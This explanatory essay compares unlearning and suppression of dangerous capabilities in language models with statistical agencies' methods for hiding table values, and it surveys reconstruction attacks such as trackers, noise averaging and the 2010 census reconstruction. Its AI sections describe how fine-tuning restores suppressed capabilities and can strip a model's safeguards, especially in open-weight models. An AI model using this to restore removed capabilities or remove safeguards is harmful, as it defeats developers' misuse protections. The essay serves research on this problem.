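# Suppressing or removing AI capabilities: lessons from statistical disclosure control

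## What it means to suppress or remove a capability

In AI safety, a capability is something a model can do across many different inputs, such as answering expert questions in virology or finding security flaws in software. Developers sometimes want a model to lack a particular capability. For example, a language model with detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens could help someone who means to do harm, so its developer may try to remove that knowledge after training or prevent the model from acquiring it. Failing a test on pathogens is some evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a model can fail such a test and regain the ability after a little further training. Statistical agencies faced a similar problem long before language models existed, because outsiders could sometimes use the numbers an agency had printed to work out the ones it had left blank in a table.

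A language model consists mostly of its *weights* (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training starts with random weights and runs through an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights at each step so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a much smaller collection, starting from the weights of a trained model. Because it takes much less computation, it is the natural way to restore an ability that a model's developer has tried to take away.

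*Unlearning* is any procedure that a developer applies to a trained model to make it forget chosen data or knowledge, whether or not the procedure works. The *forget set* is the material the model should forget, and the *retain set* is the rest, which it should keep. A *reference model* is trained in the same way but without the forget set, so it shows what perfect forgetting would have produced. Developers usually don't train one for the largest models, because training it from scratch costs about as much as training the original.

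### Documents, facts and capabilities

A request to forget may concern a document, a fact or a capability, in increasing order of difficulty. Before training, a document is a file in the dataset, and the developer can delete it. But Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which quotations and near-duplicates, among trillions of tokens, support the behaviour. When the researchers chose forget sets by matching words or exact strings, the results were often weak. A forget set chosen with the evaluation in mind stopped the recitation almost completely, but also made the model worse on texts that nobody had asked it to forget.

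Leaving a document out of training may not remove the facts it contains from a model, because other documents can state or imply them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used billion-parameter models and about six million Wikipedia articles to test what a model still gets right when an article is left out of its training. As expected, the model kept facts that other articles also contain. It also favoured the correct answer for some facts that only the missing article had stated, presumably because related articles make them easy to guess. Removal also raises a question of scope. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

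Capabilities are linked more loosely still to particular documents. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish *observed information*, the data presented to the model in training, from *latent information*, which can be derived or elicited from the patterns the model has learned. They class capabilities as higher-order concepts, which are complex combinations of the two, though they concede that the line between a simple inference and a capability is somewhat arbitrary. In their safety example, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, though hardly any single page of it is hazardous, and a developer who removed the whole curriculum would remove far too much. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) concludes that unlearning may be useful for removing data, but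 that controlling capabilities requires other approaches, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes depending on context.

A document can also still influence a model that shows no trace of its text. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems, without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse every problem in that collection and still solve other hard problems better than it would have without the training. The researchers call such a skill a *derived capability*. If the skill came from the forbidden data, fully removing the influence of those data means removing the skill too, even if it is useful.

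### Removal and suppression

Research on unlearning grew largely out of privacy law, in particular the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and originally aimed to delete one person's data from a trained model. With models that generate text and images, researchers began to use the same name for a second aim. Bogen and colleagues call the first aim *targeted removal*, which takes the effect of chosen training data out of the model, and the second *targeted suppression*, which keeps chosen content out of the model's outputs.

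The word "removal" is arguably misleading because it suggests a database, where each record has its own place and can be deleted without affecting the others. Each document used to train a model adjusts weights that other documents also adjust, and nobody can tell which part of a weight came from which document. The dependable way to remove a document is therefore to delete it from the dataset and train a new model. Some approximations need less computation, but they exist mostly for older and simpler kinds of model.

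Removing material from the training data also does not determine what a model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it did include people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognisable image of him. A user can also supply the missing material in the prompt and let the model reason from it. Suppression can block an output but leaves the information somewhere in the system, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, even if the image model itself has no information about him.

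*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to methods, sorting them by intention. *Removal-intended* methods change the weights to try to erase the trace of the forget set. The most common is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the text of a document less probable instead of more. Another, task arithmetic, fine-tunes the model on some material, records how far each weight moved, and subtracts a multiple of that movement from the original weights. *Suppression-intended* methods aim only to restrict what the model shows, even if it still encodes the material. Some train the model to reply "I don't know". Others add an instruction to the user's prompt, push the model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever the topic comes up, or lower the scores of forbidden words just before the model picks its next token.

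Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this classification sorts methods by their intended effects, which the methods may not achieve. No theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything from a large language model, and they conclude from the experiments that it mostly suppresses knowledge, since clever prompts or some fine-tuning often bring it back. More recent assessments have not overturned that view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes unlearning algorithms as a means of suppressing capabilities and lists more robust removal as a research goal. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stronger suppression need not mean better removal. Testing is therefore needed to establish whether a method has removed anything, because its name or purpose doesn't show this.

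### Likeness and cost

One possible test is likeness to the reference model. Training involves chance, in the random starting weights and the order of the documents, so training without the forget set yields a whole distribution of possible models; call it *P*. An unlearning procedure likewise yields a distribution, *Q*. Exact unlearning requires that *Q* = *P*. Approximate unlearning requires only that

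Dist(*Q*, *P*) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of the distance between distributions and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. (Certified unlearning supplies a proof that such a bound holds.) Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for this aim alone. They leave the choice of distance open, and it may compare the models' weights or merely their behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a different standard, under which a developer has completely removed a capability if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never developed it. One can express this as a *recovery cost ratio*, which divides the resources needed to restore the capability in the treated model by those needed to teach it to a reference model. A ratio near 1 indicates removal. A ratio of 0.01 means that the treated model's weights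 still save 99% of the work of learning the capability, however the model answers when questioned.

The two standards can disagree, as an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until hardly any difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. As a control, they trained a third model, with random starting weights, to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean at close to the reference model's pace. So the advantage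 came from the weights that the bilingual model had started from. A parallel experiment on removing multiplication and division had the same result.

The disagreement depends on measuring likeness by behaviour. If the treated model's weights had exactly the same distribution as the reference model's, the same further training would affect both alike, and on average neither would relearn faster. Exact unlearning in this strict sense therefore passes the cost test. Agreement in outputs is far easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the treated model will pass.

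A model can also be hard to retrain in a capability without resembling a model that never had the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on web text after filtering out the most strongly medical documents, and inserted one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every fifty ordinary training steps. It then measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained on everything. At about a billion parameters, the model with the added steps needed 2.09 million tokens, and a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. This is a recovery cost ratio of about 20 if the filtered model stands in for the reference, which it does only roughly, since some medicine surely slips through a filter. But the model with the added steps was also much worse at medicine before this retraining. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is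 higher when the model gives them lower probability, was 4.09 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 above for the filtered model. That would probably please someone worried about misuse, but someone honouring a deletion request would have to call the model a poor imitation of one that never had the data.

For a dangerous capability, the cost test looks like the better of the two, because it measures how much work an adversary must do to recover the capability. Even a perfect likeness to the reference model can preserve what the developer wanted to remove, because the reference model lacks certain data but may still have learned the capability from other documents. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat unlearning as a claim about the influence of data, and regard keeping a model silent on a subject, whatever the data say, as a separate problem of policy. The recovery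 cost ratio, however, is meaningless when the reference model already has the capability, because there is nothing left to teach it.

Even a ratio of 1 may offer little protection. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models while withholding the training signal for positions in which the king is in check. When they restored the signal, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 0.8 per cent of the tokens that a new model needs from scratch (3.1 to 7.5 per cent, including the preparatory steps to restart training). The better a model had become at the rest of chess, the fewer tokens it needed. As models improve, therefore, learning a capability for the first time becomes easier, and a ratio of 1 indicates less protection. Developers who report a ratio should also report the absolute amount of training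 required.

### When suppression is enough

How much this matters in practice depends largely on who holds the weights. Many companies keep them on their own servers and let customers only send and receive text. An attacker then has only prompts to work with, and the company can filter requests, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and fix weaknesses as they are found. Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that partial progress, which only makes a capability harder to restore, still reduces risk, particularly for models of this kind. Ren and colleagues likewise think suppression may be enough in many commercial settings. It can even be preferable, since a company might serve the restricted model to the public and keep an unrestricted one for researchers whose credentials it has checked.

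The arrangement works only while the weights stay private and nobody outside can train them. Thieves may copy the weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, and fine-tuning on a dataset that looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards.

Most of these defences disappear with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Filters belong to the system around the model, as Bogen and colleagues note, so whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to have any. The developer cannot watch what people do with their copies or call the copies back. The remaining barrier is the difficulty of restoring the capability, and only one person has to overcome it, because that person can publish the restored model. Suppression is therefore a weak basis for saying that an open-weight model no longer has a capability.

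Suppression may not be enough for personal data. A person who never agreed to the use of their records in training may have a claim to their removal, even if the model would never repeat them and the company guards the weights closely.

Official statistics offer a useful comparison because statistical agencies have long experience of hiding values that others try to recover. An agency promises to keep people's and firms' answers confidential, but it must also publish detailed tables made from those answers, so it leaves some cells blank and alters others. It cannot withdraw the tables after publication, just as a developer cannot withdraw open weights, and outsiders may combine them with anything else they know. Attempts at recovery, including the US Census Bureau's reconstruction of individual records from its own 2010 tables, persuaded some agencies that hiding values was not enough. They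 turned to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of what an agency publishes. Yoon and colleagues note that one widely used definition of approximate unlearning takes its measure of closeness from differential privacy. However, a developer who wants to remove a capability is trying to get rid of a general pattern, whereas an agency wants to keep general patterns while protecting individual records.

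## How hidden cells and noisy totals in official tables were recovered

*Statistical disclosure control* covers the methods that agencies use to publish statistics without revealing facts about individual people or firms. For business data, agencies usually use *cell suppression*, leaving certain cells of a table blank. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than ten million workplaces and reports their employment and wages by place and industry. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bureau blanks about 60 per cent of roughly 3.6 million cells. A reader can still sometimes calculate hidden figures from the ones that remain.

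### Choosing what to hide

For a count of people, an agency normally hides any cell with fewer than some small number of them, often three or five. Amounts such as wages need a different rule, because a single firm may account for nearly all of a cell however many firms it contains. The main worry is then a competitor that already knows its own figure. Under the *p% rule*, the agency works out how closely the second-largest firm in a cell could estimate the largest firm's figure. If *T* is the cell's total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the cell is sensitive when

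*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

Suppose three firms pay wages of 100, 60 and 5, and *p* is 10. The second firm subtracts its 60 from the total of 165 and concludes that the largest firm pays at most 105, which is within 5 per cent of the truth. The remainder, the third firm's 5, is less than 10 per cent of the largest firm's 100, so the agency hides the cell. If the third firm had paid 30, the second could only have concluded that the largest paid at most 130, and the agency could have published the total.

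Agencies keep the value of *p* secret because it can help a reader work out a hidden total. If a reader calculates that the total lies between 80 and 120, and knows that the agency makes every such range extend at least 20 per cent either side of the true value, the total can only be 100.

### Why one blank is not enough

Blanking only the sensitive cell does little to protect it if the agency also publishes totals. Webb and colleagues illustrate this with five businesses spread over three counties and three sectors. Bob's Building is the only business in County X and the only one in Sector 52, so the agency blanks the wages for that county and that sector. But anyone can work out the exact wages at Bob's Building by subtracting those of the other two counties, or the other two sectors, from the grand total. The agency therefore has to hide some harmless figures too, a step known as *complementary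 suppression*. In this example it could also blank the grand total and one more county, which would leave four of the table's seven figures missing to protect one business.

Even if the extra cells are chosen so that every row and column with a blank has at least two, which prevents anyone from finding a value by a single subtraction, a reader can sometimes recover a hidden value by combining several totals. Suppose that one row has three hidden cells, *u*, *v* and *w*, which add up to 5, and the next row has two, *y* and *z*, which add up to 20. From the column totals, a reader can also work out that *u* + *y* = 11 and *v* + *z* = 13. The hidden cells in the two rows add up to 25, and those in the two columns add up to 24. Only *w* is in the rows but not in these columns, so *w* = 1. This works even if *w*'s own column has several other blanks.

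When the blanks do protect a cell, they usually leave a range of possible values. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. The agency doesn't publish any single firm's employment, but it does publish totals by town and by type of business. With invented numbers of employees, the table might look like this:

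| | Brewing | Bottling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | *a* | *b* | 3 |
| South Bend | *c* | *d* | 40 |
| Total | 21 | 22 | 43 |

The four sums are *a* + *b* = 3, *c* + *d* = 40, *a* + *c* = 21 and *b* + *d* = 22. Any three of them imply the fourth, because the rows and the columns both add up to 43, so one unknown remains free. (Webb and colleagues mistakenly say that four sums of this shape in their own example have a unique solution.) In terms of *a*, the other values are *b* = 3 − *a*, *c* = 21 − *a* and *d* = 19 + *a*. The number of employees cannot be negative, so *a* must be at least 0, and it can be at most 3 because *b* would otherwise fall below 0. The table does not narrow *a* any further.

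Now suppose that the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are the county's two publicly owned beer businesses, and that another release puts employment in such businesses at 23. This gives *a* + *d* = 23. Substituting *d* = 19 + *a* gives 19 + 2*a* = 23, so *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 19 and *d* = 21. A reader who owns neither firm can't work out either one's employment from the new total alone, but can work out employment at all four firms by combining it with the older table.

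Dwork's agency is *coarsening* its data (publishing broader categories) instead of blanking cells. The same algebra applies to both methods, because both leave the reader with true sums of unknown values.

### Auditing the blanks

For tables of realistic size, agencies check whether readers could work out the hidden cells by using *linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. The auditor enters every published total as an equation and adds the condition that no hidden value is negative. The program then finds the smallest and largest possible values for each hidden cell. If the two are equal, readers can work out the cell exactly, and if they are too close together, the agency has to hide more cells. In the brewery example, the smallest and largest values for *a* are 0 and 3 after the first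 table, and both are 2 after the second release.

Massell (2001) describes how the US Census Bureau automated the choice of which cells to suppress. Since the 1987 Economic Census, its programs had treated a table as a network of flows, which works well for two-dimensional tables but has drawbacks for those with more dimensions. By 2001, general linear programming had become practical for the larger tables.

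Outsiders can run the same calculation. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) did so in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* to get usable data on employment by county and industry. The bureau had hidden 55 to 70 per cent of the most detailed cells, depending on the year, but gave a range for each. The economists combined these ranges with the requirements that counties add up to states, states to the nation, and narrow industries to broad ones. Each year's problem had five to seven million unknowns, and a university computing cluster solved it in about twenty minutes.

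One of their examples comes from Autauga County, Alabama, in 2010. The bureau published figures of 33 workers in agriculture and forestry as a whole and 27 in forestry and logging. It hid the figure for the only other branch, giving a range of 0 to 19 instead. Subtraction gives 6. By then the bureau was also altering the published figures by small random amounts, in this case by less than 2 per cent, so the true number is between 4.7 and 7.3, still a much narrower range than the bureau had meant to leave.

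Most of the cells are less exposed. Where many values fitted, Eckert and colleagues chose the one nearest the middle of the bureau's range, but they stress that it is not guaranteed to be the true figure. Further tables give an attacker more equations to work with. In *Confidentiality and linked data*, Ritchie and Smith (2018) list inferring missing values as a way to attack such figures when they are linked with other data or published periodically.

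An audit can also miss disclosures that depend on facts the auditor left out. Webb and colleagues point out that cell suppression defends against an attacker who has no outside information and only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. It isn't guaranteed to protect against someone who uses statistical methods, for instance by relying on a firm's employment seldom changing much from one quarter to the next.

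Tables about people often contain other clues, such as median and mean ages. A *reconstruction attack* uses published statistics like these to work back to the individual records behind them. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018), a paper from the Census Bureau, demonstrates this on an invented block of seven residents. The block's table hides every statistic based on one or two people, but it shows that there are three males with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. Of the more than 300,000 possible combinations of three ages from 1 to 125, only 30 fit. Garfinkel and his colleagues wrote all the table's statistics as logical constraints on the residents' age, sex, race and marital status, and gave them to a free, general-purpose solver. On a laptop, it took about two seconds to find the only set of seven records that fitted.

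Publishing less would have helped only a little. Removing the statistics for females and for males as well made eight different sets of records possible, but four of the seven residents appeared in all eight. An attacker could therefore be sure of those four without knowing which set was correct. *Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a method. It uses a program that generates claims about the hidden records, then checks whether each claim holds in every dataset that fits the published figures. In tests on household-level data from the US census, the program could establish some facts with certainty even when the published statistics were too sparse to determine the whole dataset.

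### Differencing and trackers

An agency decides what goes into the tables it prints, but many agencies now let users request their own tables online, and a user can choose requests that are easy to combine. The simplest technique is *differencing*. Suppose a user requests the total salary of everyone in a department, and then the total for everyone except people over 60. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the total salary of people over 60, which is an individual's salary if only one person is over 60.

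The natural defence is to refuse any question about a very small group, and also any question about nearly everyone, since the remainder is then a very small group. In the late 1970s Dorothy Denning and colleagues showed how to get round it with a *tracker*, a padding condition that makes a forbidden question large enough to ask. Let *C* be a description that fits only the target, and *T* a condition that fits a sizeable part of the database, such as being a woman. Then

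count(*C*) = count(*C* or *T*) + count(*C* or not *T*) − count(*T*) − count(not *T*).

Suppose a database holds 1,000 employees and refuses questions about fewer than 10 people or more than 990. The target is a man, the only physicist over 60. The user asks how many employees are women (480), how many are men (520), how many are either women or physicists over 60 (481), and how many are either men or physicists over 60 (520). The first two counts add up to 1,000 and the last two to 1,001, so there is exactly one physicist over 60. The user then asks for the total salary of each of these four groups. Subtracting the sum of the first two totals from the sum of the last two gives the physicist's salary. The system answers every question because each group has between 10 and 990 people.

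A system could log questions and refuse those that would complete such a calculation, but adding random noise is simpler. Checking questions against the log takes a great deal of computation as the log grows, and the method fails if two users pool their answers.

### Averaging the noise away

If each answer comes with fresh noise, a user can repeat the question and average the answers, so that the errors partly cancel. When the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *k* independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*, so a hundred repetitions reduce the typical error to a tenth.

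The system can block this by adding the same noise each time it answers the same question, but the user can then ask for the total in pieces. The number of people in a town equals the number of men plus the number of women, and also the number under 40 plus the number aged 40 or over. Each division uses different groups, so the noise is different too. If the noise on each answer has a standard deviation of 2, the error in a total added up from two pieces has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Averaging the totals from 200 such divisions reduces that to about 0.2, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number will almost always give the true count.

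*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) reports a successful attack on the noise method behind TableBuilder, an online tool of the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The attack even recovered counts of 1, which the method suppresses. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested it on synthetic data rather than real census data, but the bureau acknowledged that it applied to TableBuilder and said changes were coming. The researchers doubted that monitoring would solve the problem, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether a series of queries is an attack.

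Averaging works only if new noise is drawn each time a figure is computed. An agency can prevent it by altering its records once and computing every table from the altered file. But a more general result still applies to those tables, because it holds regardless of how the errors arise.

### The Dinur and Nissim theorem

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database of *n* secret bits, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Each bit is 0 or 1 and might record, for example, whether one person has a certain disease. An attacker names any subset *S* of the people and asks how many of them have it. The system gives an answer *r*(*S*) that may be wrong by up to *E*:

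|*r*(*S*) − Σ *x*ᵢ| ≤ *E*, where the sum runs over the people *i* in *S*.

The theorem is that if *E* is much smaller than √*n*, an attacker can recover all but a small fraction of the bits, with high probability and in reasonable computing time. (More precisely, *E*/√*n* must shrink towards zero as *n* grows.) The attacker needs only somewhat more than *n* questions, each about a randomly chosen subset.

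The attack uses a linear program, much as an agency's audit does. The attacker looks for numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₙ between 0 and 1 whose sum over each subset is within *E* of the answer received. Such numbers exist because the true bits meet this condition. The attacker then rounds each *z*ᵢ to 0 or 1 to get the reconstructed database.

A quite different database could not fit the answers equally well. If a guess differs from the truth in *k* places, a random subset contains each of these places with probability one half. The guess is too high at some of them and too low at others, so the total discrepancy over the subset varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √*k*/2. If *k* is a fixed fraction of *n*, this spread is proportional to √*n*. But if the guess fits an answer to within *E*, its sum over the subset can differ from the true sum by at most 2*E*, which is much smaller. Each random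 question therefore has a good chance of ruling the guess out.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and every answer is within 2 of the truth. A guess that is wrong about 500 people has a discrepancy with a standard deviation of about 11. It can fit an answer only if that discrepancy is 4 or less, which happens at most about 31 per cent of the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible databases, but each question cuts the expected number of guesses that have 500 or more errors and still fit by more than two thirds. After 7,000 questions, the chance that any such guess remains is negligible. The full proof must also handle fractional values, because the linear program uses them, and this takes more questions and a finer argument.

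Dinur and Nissim also considered an attacker with unlimited computing power who asks for the sum over every possible subset of people. Such an attacker can pick any database that fits all the answers to within *E* and will be wrong about at most 4*E* people. For the subset of people whose true value is 1 and guessed value is 0, the true and guessed sums are both within *E* of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*. That difference equals the number of people in the subset, so the subset has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker recovers at least 96 per cent of the database. A real attacker could not ask so many questions, but the result shows that a system that answers every question can protect the database only if some answers have large errors.

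The theorem still allows useful statistics. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, and an error of that size hardly matters in a count of 4,000, though it would make a count of 12 worthless. A system can also limit the number of questions it answers. An agency therefore has to ration accuracy across all the questions it answers, an idea that differential privacy later made precise.

Attackers can also recover data without a system that accepts queries on arbitrary subsets. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes a general method in which the attacker turns the released statistics into approximate linear equations, *A***s** ≈ **z**, and solves them for the secret column **s**. A table with suppressed cells is the special case in which the equations are exact.

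### A test on a commercial system

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried the attack on Diffix, a commercial product that lets analysts query a confidential database and adds noise to the answers. Its maker, Aircloak, was offering rewards to anyone who could defeat its protection. The attack succeeded against the production software, on a real dataset that Aircloak had set up for testing. Cohen and Nissim attribute the weakness to the fact that Diffix gave an unlimited number of highly accurate answers, which met the conditions of the 2003 theorem.

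*Diffix Elm* (2022), which documents a later version of Diffix, explains how an attacker can get counts for random subsets of people, even though users cannot list the people they want to include in a count. Many databases have a column of randomly assigned identifiers. The attacker asks for a count of the people whose identifier has a given character in a given position. Because the characters are random, this selects what amounts to a random subset. The attacker has to know the identifiers of the people in question, which limits who can do it, but an employee of a company that shares its customer data might well have them.

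The test was staged and nobody's records leaked, but it shows that the theorem's assumptions can hold in software that a company was selling as private, and that restricting the form of the questions may not stop someone from querying random subsets.

### Judging a release as a whole

Whether a published figure is safe depends on what else has been published. An employment total of 23 for two firms revealed nothing until a reader compared it with the earlier table, and each answer in the tracker attack described hundreds of people. Checking each value separately would miss both disclosures. Testing a language model one question at a time can similarly miss what its answers reveal in combination.

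On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned *noise infusion*, the practice of protecting statistics by randomly altering records or totals, from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The department's stated aim is accuracy. But a coarsened figure, even a rounded one, is still a true statement about the records, so an attacker can rely on it as a constraint. To make recovery harder, the two bureaus now have to publish less data or less detail. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which opposes the order, reports that it has already delayed the one-year results of the American Community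 Survey indefinitely.

An agency also has to allow for figures that others publish. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages has 54 separate owners: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each can publish statistics from its own part of the data under its own laws. Webb and colleagues warn of a *composition attack*, in which, for example, Pennsylvania releases extra figures about its own businesses that let someone work out hidden values for businesses in New York. The bureau cannot foresee every such combination, and it cannot tell which hidden values in existing tables a new table of its own might reveal. According to Webb and colleagues, this uncertainty prevents it from publishing new statistics from data it already holds.

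## The 2010 census reconstruction and the dispute over it

The US Census Bureau ran a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 census. Using only tables it had already published, it tried to rebuild the records of all 308.7 million people counted, and then to put names to them. The results led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census, and started a long argument about how to tell a disclosure from a good guess. Abowd, Adams and colleagues, who all did the work as employees or contractors of the Bureau, give the fullest account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023).

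### What protected the 2010 tables

The Bureau first used *swapping*, which exchanges the locations of some households, so a record listed in one neighbourhood may describe people who live in another. Nobody outside the Bureau knew which households it had swapped, so it could say that any given record might not be genuine. The Bureau then compiled the swapped records into tables, many of which went down to the *census block*, the smallest area it uses. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, and some had only one resident.

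The Bureau considered the swapped file too risky to publish. It released individual records only as a 10 per cent sample, with some details altered or blurred and no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Tables made from the same file had none of these restrictions. Statistical agencies had worked this way for about half a century because they assumed that combining people's records into counts made the information safer. But if outsiders can turn the counts back into records, they have the complete, block-level file that the agency refused to release.

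### Solving for the records

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of these sets, which contained about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas. Some tables gave counts for each block by sex and age, the same counts for different racial and ethnic groups, and a breakdown of race into 63 categories. Others gave single years of age for *tracts*, which are larger areas containing many blocks.

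One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Anyone can combine these tables by hand to get the full description, which no single table contains. For larger blocks, the researchers used a commercial solver to find a set of records that matched all the published counts.

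Two of the tables together determine the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block. Any reconstruction that matches the tables is therefore right about sex and age band, and can be wrong only about race, ethnicity and exact age within a band.

Several sets of records might fit the same tables, so the researchers calculated how much any two solutions could differ. If ages are given in bands, only one set of records fits in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file. The calculation needs no confidential data, so attackers could do it themselves and learn which blocks they had solved exactly. An earlier run with 32 sets of tables gave exact solutions for 82.9 million people, and adding two sets of tables about race raised that by 14.3 million.

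An exact solution reproduces the swapped file, which differs slightly from what people told the census. The swapped file matches the original responses for 96.4 per cent of people overall but for only 74 per cent in blocks with fewer than ten residents, so the lone man in Yankton may have lived somewhere else. When Abowd and colleagues compared their reconstruction with the confidential, unswapped file, 91.9 per cent of records agreed on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6 per cent agreed when the exact year of age also had to match.

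### Attaching names

Reconstructed records contain no names. To simulate re-identification, the researchers used four commercial databases that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011, which listed people's names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. They converted each address to a census block. For each reconstructed record, a program then searched the commercial data for a person who had not already been matched and had the same block, sex and age. If it found none, it looked for someone in the same age band instead. It then gave the matched person the race and ethnicity in the record.

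The researchers call the result a *putative* re-identification because an outsider would not yet know whether it was right. They checked it against the confidential file and counted it as *confirmed* if the same person appeared there in the same block with the same sex, age (or age band), race and ethnicity. *Precision* is the share of putative re-identifications that they confirmed.

With the commercial data, the attack made 166.1 million putative re-identifications. The researchers confirmed 68.5 million of them, a precision of 41.2 per cent. Much of the error came from the commercial data, in which only 37 per cent of entries agreed with a census record on the person, block, sex and age band. The researchers therefore also tried a best case for the attacker, using everyone's block, sex and age from the confidential file but not race or ethnicity. This gave 208.5 million confirmed re-identifications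 and a precision of 77.9 per cent.

The figure usually quoted from this work, 52 million, comes from the first results, which John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, presented in 2019. That version made 138 million putative re-identifications with commercial data and confirmed 52 million of them, equal to 17 per cent of the population. The 68.5 million figure is a refined estimate that replaces it. The newer paper gives this as 23.9 per cent of the commercial records, not of the population. Both figures count every person whose race and ethnicity the attack got right, including people for whom almost anyone would have guessed correctly.

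### What guessing alone would achieve

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper made this objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022). They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. To supply one, they filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. A random combination of age and sex matched someone in a block 52.6 per cent of the time. They estimated that if the guesser also assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41 per cent of guesses would match on all four characteristics. The Bureau had reported about 46 per cent for its reconstruction, so most of its matches appeared to be due to chance.

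Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counts too many matches. If a block has one man aged 40 and a guesser names ten men aged 40, Ruggles and Van Riper's method counts all ten as matches, whereas the Bureau's counts only one. I think the proof of uniqueness is a stronger reply for the Bureau.

 The tables for 97 million people's blocks allow only one set of records, and chance has no part in that.

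Paul Francis, who designed the Diffix query system, argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that the Bureau had mistaken inference for disclosure. The Bureau's best-case attacker knew people's age, sex and address, and inferred race and ethnicity with 75 per cent precision for 85 per cent of respondents. Francis used the 2020 tables, which differential privacy protects, and assumed that everyone belonged to the majority group in their block. Knowing only people's addresses, he could reach 75 per cent precision for 98 per cent of them. He did not conclude that the 2020 tables were unsafe. A census exists partly so that people can learn what neighbourhoods are like, and if a test counts that as a breach, every useful table will fail it.

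The Bureau's researchers agree with him on this principle. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white in 2020, so anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably white. The inference would be just as good if she had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own record being in the data. To test this, they would ideally delete one person's record, redo the swapping, the tables and the attack, and repeat this for everyone, but that would take far too much computation.

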